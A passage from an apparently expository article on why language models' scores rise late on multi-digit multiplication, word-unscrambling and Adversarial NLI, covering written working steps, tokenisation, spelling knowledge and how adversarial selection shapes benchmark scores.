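| 3,847 × 2,000 | 7,694,000 | 10,229,173 |

The thousands digit of the answer now comes from the last addition, 2,535,173 + 7,694,000. It is 5 + 4 with no carry. Because the earlier results are already written out, the model only has to attend to two digits and check one carry instead of combining ten products. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides the work into even smaller steps: multiplying two digits, adding a one-digit carry to the result, picking out a digit, and attaching it to the left of the answer. To multiply 5,847 by 2, the model works out 7 × 2 = 14, writes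 4 and carries 1, then works out 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and continues until it reaches 11,694.

The steps help only if each one is easy. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters that broke 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and 80 × 3. It got the one-digit products and the zeros right, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. But it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication, because the format required it to add as many as nine partial products in a single step. The examples Bai and colleagues used avoid this problem by including a running total after each addition.

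Writing out steps also changes how the score depends on length. To answer at once, the model needs an attention pattern that combines many digits, and it either has that pattern or does not. With written steps, a longer number mostly means more steps of a kind the model can already do, so the score falls gradually as errors accumulate, as Dziri and colleagues' argument implies.

### A skill that greedy answering hides

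A model may have learned the steps of long multiplication and still score zero because it rarely starts to write them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 808,000 products of two four-digit, five-digit or seven-digit numbers. Depending on the run, 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples included the full long multiplication, and the rest went straight from question to answer.

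When all the examples had steps, the models soon learned to write them and get the answer right. When only 10% or 25% of the examples had steps, accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout pre-training. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In most settings accuracy quickly rose to about 100%, and the answers became longer.

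The zero came from greedy answering, which means always writing the most probable next token. After the question, the text continues with either the first step or a marker that announces the final answer. If 25% of the training examples have steps, a model that predicts well gives 25% probability to starting the steps and 75% to the marker. Greedy answering therefore always picks the marker, and the model has to guess the product without writing the steps. If tokens are instead drawn at random according to their probabilities, the model writes the steps in about a quarter of its attempts and gets those right. Tsilivis and colleagues saw this in some runs, where accuracy with random drawing jumped to roughly the share of examples with steps while greedy accuracy stayed near zero. By this reasoning, greedy answering should switch from failing to succeeding when the share passes 50%, and they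 found unstable results close to that value.

Reinforcement learning then only has to change how often the model writes the steps. Take the simplest version, in which the model retrains on its own correct answers. If it writes steps in a share $p$ of its attempts and always gets those right, and its direct guesses are right with probability $g$, the share after one round is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

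On a yes-or-no question, where $g$ is one half, the share of answers with steps grows from 25% to 40% after one round and 57% after two. Direct guesses at a long product are almost never right, so nearly all the correct answers have steps and the share rises to almost 100% after one round. The formula is only a rough guide for multiplication, because the researchers used a more elaborate method there.

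Reinforcement learning failed when the models had no hidden skill to bring out. With seven-digit numbers and steps in 10% of the examples, the models had not learned the steps in any of three runs, even after 38 hours on a graphics processor. Reinforcement learning therefore does not create the ability to multiply from nothing, although it appears to on a graph of greedy accuracy.

These results matter for any threshold that researchers measure without written steps. In Tsilivis and colleagues' runs, a checkpoint that scored zero under greedy decoding could already multiply in some of its attempts, so the score mostly reflected how often the training text showed the steps. Researchers might not have detected this skill with a continuous measure either, because the probability of the right product immediately after the question is tiny even in a model that gets the product right whenever it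 writes the steps. To find the skill, they would have to sample many answers or put the start of a calculation into the prompt.

GPT-3 had to answer the arithmetic prompts without writing out steps, so any threshold in those results applies to answering directly. With written steps, the threshold would depend on when a model learns the multiplication table and short sums. These are probably more common in ordinary text than long products, so the quanta model predicts that a model learns them at a higher loss. Testing the same checkpoints with and without written steps would show how far apart the two thresholds are.

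Whether ordinary pre-training resembles these experiments depends on how much correct step-by-step working the training text contains. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that web text contains some, even for hard tasks, but that it is rare. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K word problems and kept the working in only 5% of the solutions. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions, and reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. However, Llama's pre-training data already included a lot of mathematics, so the fine-tuning examples were not its only source of written steps.

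### Long multiplication in 2026

Without written steps or tools, recent models multiply small numbers well but can fail on fairly short ones. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer and tried every pair of numbers in order of size. The model made no errors on numbers up to 126, then gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. The test stopped at the first mistake, so it does not show how often the model fails on larger numbers.

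Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of chat models, on all products up to 99 × 99. Accuracy rose from 55.0% at 500 million parameters to 93.2% at 7 billion and 98.6% at 72 billion. The smallest model did almost twice as well as GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication with a 350th of the parameters, which suggests that the training data matter a lot. The correlation between accuracy and how often the numbers appear in web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from recalling memorised products to using a procedure.

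Bolton and colleagues tested small base models, which have had little or no training beyond pre-training, and let them generate only ten tokens. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products of two two-digit numbers right, 2.6% for two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% for a three-digit and a four-digit number. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right for two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. So it often got the approximate size of the answer and whether a digit was odd or even, but not the digit itself. Most of the other models showed this pattern weakly or not at all.

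Models that can write at length do better. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures accuracy against arithmetic load, the total number of digits in the question times the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64. The table shows accuracy from the paper's fitted curves for numbers without zeros.

| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
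|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |

These estimates come from smooth curves that explain about half of the variation in most models, so the small percentages are unreliable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to five-digit numbers. In a longer test it began to fail at a load of about 360, for example on the product of two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set of questions that they finished in minutes. Its accuracy probably came from writing out far more of the calculation.

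The length of numbers that models can multiply has grown quickly. Yuntian Deng, one of Bai's co-authors, told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, and that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven products of increasing length, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model was marked correct on that product in May 2025, but a rounding error had made its answer key wrong, so the test could have rejected an exact answer. Nobody reran the older models, so the update doesn't show how much of the improvement on nine-digit numbers is real.

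## Unscrambling the letters of a word

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 five tasks in which it had to restore a distorted word. They used the 10,000 most common words with 5 to 14 letters.

| Task | Change to the word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cycled letters | letters move from the end to the front | lyinevitab → inevitably |
| Harder anagram | only the first and last letters stay in place | criroptuon → corruption |
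| Easier anagram | the first two and last two letters stay in place | opoepnnt → opponent |
| Inserted symbols | a random punctuation mark or space follows each letter | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession |
| Reversed word | the letters run backwards | stcejbo → objects |

The next table shows the percentage of words each model restored, with 100 solved examples in the prompt. Chance is close to zero.

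| Parameters | Cycled letters | Harder anagram | Easier anagram | Inserted symbols | Reversed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4.63 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 350M | 9.27 | 1.27 | 4.80 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 760M | 10.7 | 2.13 | 7.59 | 2.19 | 0.00 |
| 1.3B | 14.5 | 3.05 | 9.87 | 4.18 | 0.17 |
| 2.7B | 16.7 | 3.81 | 12.6 | 6.61 | 0.24 |
| 6.7B | 21.9 | 5.49 | 18.9 | 11.0 | 0.30 |
| 13B | 27.7 | 8.38 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 0.42 |
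| 175B | 37.9 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 67.2 | 0.44 |

Finnveden counted letter scrambling among the three outliers on his loss plot in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, but of the three it fits the pattern of late improvement least well. Average accuracy over the five tasks rises with each increase in model size, from 1.4% to 32.1%. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 post that judged the growth curves mostly by eye, describes accuracy as growing linearly with model size on cycled letters, polynomially on anagrams, and almost exponentially on the other two tasks. Only the inserted-symbols task shows a steep late rise. Accuracy on reversed words stays near zero at every size, and the full-size model restored only 44 of the 10,000.

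Brown and colleagues pointed out that cycled letters and anagrams require some search, because no fixed rule recovers the original word. A fixed rule does recover a reversed word, yet reversal was by far the hardest task. Removing inserted symbols also follows a fixed rule, and the largest model did best on it. Reversal and symbol removal differ in how the model receives the letters.

### Cutting a word into tokens

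Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. BPE starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new token, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

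According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), "strawberry" typically becomes three tokens: st, raw and berry. Seven merges, invented here for illustration, are enough to produce them:

| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| none | s t r a w b e r r y |
| s + t | st r a w b e r r y |
| e + r | st r a w b er r y |
| r + a | st ra w b er r y |
| ra + w | st raw b er r y |
| r + y | st raw b er ry |
| b + er | st raw ber ry |
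| ber + ry | st raw berry |

The model receives only the position of each token in the vocabulary, so nothing in its input shows that "berry" contains two r's. Scrambling the word also changes the tokens:

| Input | Tokens after the same seven merges |
|---|---|
| rystrawber (cycled) | ry, st, raw, ber |
| srtwabrery (harder anagram) | s, r, t, w, a, b, r, er, y |
| yrrebwarts (reversed) | ten single letters |

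Cycling leaves "st" and "raw" intact, so the model can recognise parts of the original. This may be why the smallest GPT-3 models did better on cycled letters than on the other tasks. A real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges and would join more letters in the other two inputs, often into misleading tokens. For example, it might turn the end of the reversed word into "warts".

To restore a reversed word, the model has to know the letters of each fragment in order, reverse them, and find the word they spell. Symbols inserted between letters keep them apart, so the model reads each letter separately and only has to recognise the word.

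### Indirect evidence about spelling

People rarely write down how a word is spelled, because readers can see it. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, express this as low mutual information between a word's letters $C$ and the surrounding text $X$:

$$I(X;C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\right]$$

This is zero when the surrounding text gives no information about the letters, and they argue that it is close to zero in practice. In the quanta model, spelling would be a rarely used skill that models learn late.

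Language models learn some spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained probes to predict from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter, and the probes generally did better on larger models. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test with tokens of matched length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Chance was 50%, and the probes were 84.0% accurate on GPT-J, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 66.7% on a small model that the researchers trained. On the small model, accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

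By training further models on altered text, Sato and Sasano traced this knowledge to four sources:

- **Merges.** If a tokeniser merges c and k early, a token that ends in c will rarely come before one that starts with k. The order of tokens therefore carries information about their letters. Probes still reached 58.2% after the researchers had replaced every letter in the training text at random.
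- **Spelling rules.** In English, "ck" rarely starts a word. With a tokeniser that cut words into groups of three letters, probes reached 80.3% on tokens from inside words, but only 50.1% on tokens that start a word.
- **Meaning.** Words with similar spellings can have related meanings, such as slip, slide and slope.
- **Grammar.** Endings such as -ly and -ed mark the role of a word. Removing them from the training text lowered probe accuracy by three to four points.

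Probe accuracy on the small model rose steadily during training, from 61.4% at the first checkpoint to 66.7% at the last. This fits the gradual growth of most of GPT-3's letter scores. But the probes test only whether a letter is present, and unscrambling also requires its position. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, found that models did worse on questions about a letter's position when the letter was in a longer token. According to Sato and Sasano, another benchmark, *CUTE* (2024), showed that models were fairly good at recognising whether a word contains a letter, but poor at inserting and reordering letters.

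### Letter tasks learned from scratch

To study when letter skills appear, Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers only on text-editing tasks. Seven tasks dealt with whole words, such as reversing their order, and 12 with letters, such as deleting every r or writing each word backwards. The "words" were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and each was a single token. Vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Every input was a sequence of 16 random words, so the models could not use meaning or spelling rules.

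Scores on the letter tasks stayed at zero for a long time and then rose quickly. The rise came later for larger vocabularies and longer words. The researchers recorded the training step at which accuracy passed 0.5%. The table shows this step on four-letter words for plain models and models with an added letter module.

| Vocabulary | Size of plain model | Plain model | With letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
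| 8,192 | 10 million parameters | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

They explain the sudden onset with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into one network. They took the idea from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which applied it to how models learn the properties of concepts. Here, the concepts are tokens and the properties are their letters. Suppose there are $|V|$ tokens and $k$ properties, and the model has learned each possible link with probability $p$. A token then has $pk$ links on average, and a property has $p|V|$. Two steps from any token lead to about $p^2|V|k$ others, and the network spreads once this number exceeds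 1. The critical probability is therefore

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V|k}}$$

At that point the model has learned $p_c|V|k = \sqrt{|V|k}$ links. Cosma and colleagues set $k$ to the number of letters in a token. When they divided the training steps by $\sqrt{|V|k}$, the curves for different vocabularies rose at about the same point.

The results in the table are consistent with this. Doubling the vocabulary should delay the onset by a factor of 1.41, and the measured factor was 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest. If a model needed a fixed number of examples of every token, the factor would be 2, because each token would appear half as often. However, a square-root law doesn't prove that percolation is the cause.

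Exact-match scoring probably makes the onset look more sudden than it is. Reversing a sequence of 16 four-letter words means getting 64 letters right, so a model with independent errors needs about 92% accuracy per letter to score even 0.5%. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact match affects the curves, but cite evidence from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that the turning point is the same when measured with log-probabilities.

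The letter module is a one-layer transformer that reads the letters of each token. The main model still reads and writes tokens, but its layers can also attend to the letters of the current and earlier tokens. The module added 1 million parameters to the 10-million-parameter model, which then learned the letter tasks about as early as a plain model with 150 million parameters. Vocabulary size made much less difference with the module. Shrinking the module barely changed the results, which suggests that the plain models were limited more by missing information about letters than by capacity.

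The researchers also trained on Wikipedia sentences, split into tokens by the GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 tokenisers. The model with the module learned the letter tasks, but the plain model did not. Both were trained only on editing tasks, so the result doesn't show when a model trained on ordinary text would learn to spell. GPT-3's curves may also be smoother because real words vary in frequency, and a model can learn to spell common tokens long before rare ones.

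### Groups of digits

Tokenisation also affects arithmetic, because the model has to identify which digits each token contains to line up the columns of a sum. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3's tokeniser has single tokens for only some three-digit numbers, with no clear pattern, and splits four-digit numbers in several different ways. Later models split numbers more regularly. PaLM, LLaMA 2 and Mistral use one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three from the left.

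Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. They inserted a comma after every third digit from the right, which forced the tokeniser to group the digits from that side.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
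| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With grouping from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. With grouping from the left, this isn't true when the answer has more digits than either number. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those problems right, but on the others it did about as well as it did with commas. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. Accuracy didn't depend on the number of carries.

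Other separators, such as spaces or # signs, worked about as well as commas. Adding separators to numbers grouped from the left did not help, so the gain did not come from the extra tokens. GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when the prompt had it rewrite the problem with commas before answering, so it could regroup the digits but did not do so reliably when it answered immediately. The accuracy gap between the two groupings was smaller in larger models.

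According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B also groups digits in threes from the left, so a digit's distance from the right-hand end depends on the number's length. Commas group digits but still don't mark whether a group stands for thousands or millions, as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out.

### How much of the arithmetic threshold is tokenisation

The 8.25% score shows that tokenisation alone can keep a capable model near chance on one kind of sum. Tokenisation could therefore explain much of GPT-3's difficulty with four- and five-digit numbers, which its tokeniser splits irregularly. The full-size model was also less accurate per digit on these sums than on three-digit ones, as one would expect if it had trouble lining up the columns.

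Tokenisation is a weaker explanation for two-digit sums, because Fu and colleagues could use probes to read a number's last digit even from a small model's number vectors. Bai and colleagues' small transformers failed at multiplication even though they could attend to each digit separately. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists tokenisation as one of four structural causes of number errors, along with how models encode position, the arrangement of number vectors and the training text.

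OpenAI used one tokeniser for all eight GPT-3 models, so we can't separate these causes by comparing the models' scores. To test them directly, one could train models of several sizes on the same text, once with irregular number tokens and once with one token per digit, and compare the loss per character at which addition rises above chance.

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) split the same text in different random ways during pre-training, so that a model saw a word both whole and in pieces. Models trained this way learned details of spelling that standard models missed. Ni concludes that tokeniser or architecture changes that help models trained from scratch often can't be applied after pre-training.

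### Letter tasks in recent models

Counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known letter task because capable models often answered two. Tokenisation is only part of the reason, since a model in an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two r's.

Models of many sizes, both open and proprietary, averaged 50.3% on the wider set of counting and position questions in *CharBench*. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but that small variations still led GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini to wrong answers in November 2025. Gemini failed when the question had an extra r in "strawberry" and a remark in brackets, and counting the r's in a made-up word also caused errors. The paper also presents signs that developers trained recent models on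 the strawberry question itself. These few hand-picked failures show that the weakness persisted at the end of 2025, but not how common it was or whether newer models still have it.

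## Adversarial NLI, a test written to defeat language models

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) tests natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether a claim follows from a passage (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One passage is about Eduard Schulte, a German industrialist who was one of the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust. The claim is that he was the only person to warn them. The right answer is contradiction, because "one of the first" implies that others did too. A claim that Schulte was German would follow from the passage, and a claim that he had two children would be neutral.

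The person who wrote the Schulte claim was trying to fool a particular model, which wrongly answered neutral. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected thousands of such questions for *Adversarial NLI*. They wanted a test that would last, because models had quickly caught up with earlier ones. They also cited evidence that models did well on those earlier tests partly by exploiting patterns in how people had written the questions.

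### Three rounds of writing

A writer on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk received a passage and one of the three answers. The writer had to write a claim for which that answer was right but the adversary model would choose a different one. The writer saw the model's probabilities immediately and, if the model had answered correctly, tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.

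Two other people then checked each claim that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer's answer, the claim counted as verified. If they disagreed, a third person decided. After each round, the researchers trained a new adversary on the claims collected so far and started again with new passages.

| Round | Adversary model | Its training data | Source of passages | Verified errors per 100 claims | Test questions |
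|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | several copies of RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | several copies of RoBERTa | the same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others | 8.6 | 1,200 |

BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that read a whole text at once and need further training for each task. SNLI and MNLI are large sets of ordinary inference questions, and FEVER pairs factual claims with evidence. In rounds 2 and 3, a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa answered each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of one copy. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts to produce a verified question in round 1 and 6.4 in the later rounds.

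The test sets contain only verified questions that the model got wrong, with equal numbers of each of the three answers. The training sets also include the questions it got right.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose an adversary model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The test consists of the 20 it got wrong, so the adversary scores zero. A second model of equal skill gets 72 of the 80 right and 8 of the 20. It scores 80% on all the questions but 40% on the filtered test, where guessing gives 33%. A better model gets 76 and 14 right, which raises the overall score by 10 points to 90% and the filtered score by 30 points to 70%.

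The size of the effect depends on how often two models make the same mistakes. For two models with the same accuracy $a$, and a correlation $\varphi$ between their right answers,

$$\text{filtered score} = a\,(1 - \varphi)$$

If the models' mistakes are unrelated, $\varphi$ is 0 and the second model still scores 80%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, $\varphi$ is 1 and the second model scores 0%. In the example, $\varphi$ is 0.5.

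The table uses invented numbers and adds two weaker models. One guesses, and the other has learned some of the adversary's patterns, including ones that lead to wrong answers.

| Model | Right among the adversary's 80 | Right among the other 20 | All questions | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33% | 33% |
| Weaker, with similar habits | 56 | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Equal skill | 72 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
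| Better | 76 | 14 | 90% | 70% |

Accuracy on all the questions rises steadily from row to row, but on the filtered test it falls below chance, then recovers and climbs quickly. Filtering alone can therefore produce a late, steep rise, and the adversary's skill largely determines where the rise begins.

### Where ANLI departs from the example

Nie and colleagues had writers target the model's weaknesses and gave them feedback after every attempt, so the writers' questions should be more misleading than ones filtered from a fixed set. The scores of models with further training on inference questions support this.

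| Model and training data | MNLI | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI (adversary in round 1) | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa: plus FEVER, round 1 (adversary in round 2) | 90.9 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa: plus round 2 (adversary in round 3) | 91.0 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa: all of these plus round 3 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

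The first adversary scores zero on its own round, as in the example. The later ones score about 20%, because each question had fooled only one of several copies. RoBERTa does worse than the example suggests even when it isn't the adversary. Trained only on SNLI and MNLI, it scores well below chance on rounds 2 and 3, so the writers had found weaknesses that its whole family shares. It scores four points higher than BERT on MNLI but almost seven points lower on round 3, the same dip below chance as in the invented model.

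None of the smaller GPT-3 models scored clearly below chance (one third) on ANLI, so they seem to have been guessing rather than following misleading habits. GPT-3 had no special training on inference questions, and the ANLI questions weren't written to fool it, so its mistakes may also have had less in common with RoBERTa's.

### Habits that ordinary tests reward

People who write false claims tend to use words such as "never", so a model can do fairly well on ordinary inference tests without reading the passages. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the claims from SNLI and MNLI without the passages. It scored 62.0% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, but only 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds of ANLI.

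However, ANLI also has patterns that help a model guess the answer from the claim alone. When the training data included ANLI, the model that saw only the claims scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. Adding the passages raised its scores by only about two points, to 48.9% and 44.4%. GPT-3's best result, 40.2% on round 3, was lower than the score of the trained model that never saw the passages.

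Large language models also benefit from such cues on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the questions, which left many of them difficult or impossible for a person to answer. They then measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{score without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal score} - \text{chance}}$$

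The models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of it on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. GPT-4o, for example, kept 56% on MNLI and 26% on ANLI.

One possible explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available. To test this, the researchers collected 368 new questions about events and Wikipedia articles from after 1 September 2026. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on claims in the style of MNLI than on claims written without its best-known cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers instead removed the small words that carry the cues. Memorisation can't explain results on new questions, so the cues themselves probably matter.

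A model with a partial grasp of inference can therefore gain points early on MNLI but gains far fewer on ANLI. Its ANLI score would then rise later, even if its understanding grew steadily.

### The comparison format

Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 weak at some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, including ANLI. They thought this might also explain its comparatively low scores on RTE and CommitmentBank (CB), two ordinary inference tests. RTE has two possible answers, and CB has the same three as ANLI. If the two-text format were the main obstacle in ANLI, GPT-3 should have done badly on both of these tests too.

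With solved examples in the prompt, the full-size GPT-3 scored 72.9% on RTE. On CB it scored 46.4% without examples and 82.1% with them, according to the comparison tables in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The same model averaged 37.0% on ANLI. The CB development set has only 56 questions, so each is worth 1.8 points, but the 45-point gap between CB and ANLI is far too large to be noise. The full-size model could compare a claim with a passage and choose among three answers, so the format alone can't have kept it near chance on ANLI.

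Format better explains the smaller models' failures. The six smallest were close to chance on RTE too, and a model that can't answer ordinary inference questions will fail on ANLI however its questions were selected. The 13-billion-parameter model is the most informative case because it scored 60.6% on RTE but was still at chance on ANLI. Selection or greater difficulty has to explain why performance improves later on ANLI than on RTE.

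Brown and colleagues also suggested that GPT-3's left-to-right processing might matter, because its internal representation of the passage can't take the later claim into account. BERT and RoBERTa process the passage and claim together. But Google's PaLM also processes text from left to right, and it scored 69.1% on round 1 of ANLI and 67.6% on WiC, the two-way test of word meaning on which GPT-3 was at chance. Left-to-right processing may make such tasks harder, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning them.

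A bias toward one answer could also hide a model's ability to distinguish the answers. A model that always answers "neutral" scores 33.3% on a balanced test, even if it consistently gives "contradiction" a higher probability on the questions where that is right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all questions before picking the highest. The correction raised scores by up to 10 points on questions without nouns. If the smaller GPT-3 models were strongly biased, some of their chance-level scores may have hidden a weak ability to distinguish the answers. Rescoring their answers with this correction would test that.

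### What the questions demand

ANLI questions may be harder than those in other tests for reasons other than being written to fool a model. Nearly all ANLI passages are longer than 20 words, compared with fewer than 40% in MNLI. Numbers appear in 72% of ANLI's round 1 passages and 16% of MNLI's.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, classified the reasoning behind all 3,200 questions in the development sets, which are separate from the test sets. A linguist spent several hundred hours marking the questions, and marked a type of reasoning only if a person would need it to reach the answer. One question can have several types. The table shows the share of questions with each type and the average probability that ALBERT, the best of the eight models they examined, assigned to the right answer.

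| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | ALBERT's probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 0.61 |
| Numbers, dates, ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.64 |
| Negation, comparison, idioms and similar | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 0.63 |
| Pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 0.61 |
| Wordplay, word order, implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 0.56 |

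ALBERT had been trained on ANLI, and its probabilities for the five types differ by only 0.08. If one missing skill held scores down, the questions that needed it should be harder than the rest, but all the types are hard. More than half of the questions need outside facts or a sense of what is plausible. A model acquires such knowledge bit by bit, so one would expect scores to rise gradually rather than suddenly. However, this evidence comes from models that read the whole text at once, and different types might be difficult for a language model with a few examples in its prompt.

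Williams and colleagues suggest that questions about numbers became rarer partly because the adversary models had learned to handle them, but the change of sources seems more important. Rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia, and the share of questions about numbers fell by only about two percentage points between them. The share halved in round 3, where only one question in six came from Wikipedia. Across all rounds, numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia questions but only 3.5% of those based on fiction.

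The classification is somewhat uncertain. A second expert reclassified 300 of the questions and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the broad types. Agreement on the 40 narrower types was 91%, but agreement on rare types is high even by chance. Two people who each assign a type to a random 5% of questions will agree about 90% of the time.

The eight models made similar mistakes. The predictions of the five that had trained on all of ANLI correlated at 0.54 to 0.65 with one another, but only at 0.36 to 0.47 with the right answers, although their common training data probably made them more alike. Selection lowers a score most when models share mistakes.

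### Disputed and outdated labels

Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also raises the share with errors in the answer key. Suppose two of the 100 questions in the earlier example have the wrong official answer, and the adversary answers both correctly. Its answers are marked wrong, so both questions are among the 20 kept, and the share of mislabeled questions rises from 2% to 10%.

ANLI's human checks were meant to exclude claims that fooled the model only because they were ambiguous or labeled with the wrong answer. In round 1, 29.7% of claims appeared to fool the model, but only 18.3% of all claims did so and also passed the check. In rounds 2 and 3, about half of the apparent successes failed the check.

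The checks seem to have worked fairly well. Williams and colleagues report that the linguist disagreed with the official answer on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of questions in the three rounds, and that ambiguous questions were similarly rare. Even if 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect reader would score about 95%, so bad labels can't explain scores near 33%.

Disputed answers matter more for models that do well. Individual verifiers agreed with the writer's answer on 84% to 86% of questions, about the same as for SNLI and MNLI. An ordinary reader would therefore probably score around 85%, although verification had already removed the most disputed questions.

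Some answers depend on how one reads a word. In one round 3 passage, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the claim is that he gave some of it. The official answer is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". In logic, though, anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it, so entailment is a reasonable answer too.

Other answers are out of date. A round 2 passage describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film, and the claim is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The official answer is entailment, which was right in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so contradiction is a reasonable answer for a model that uses the current date.

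### Scores after GPT-3

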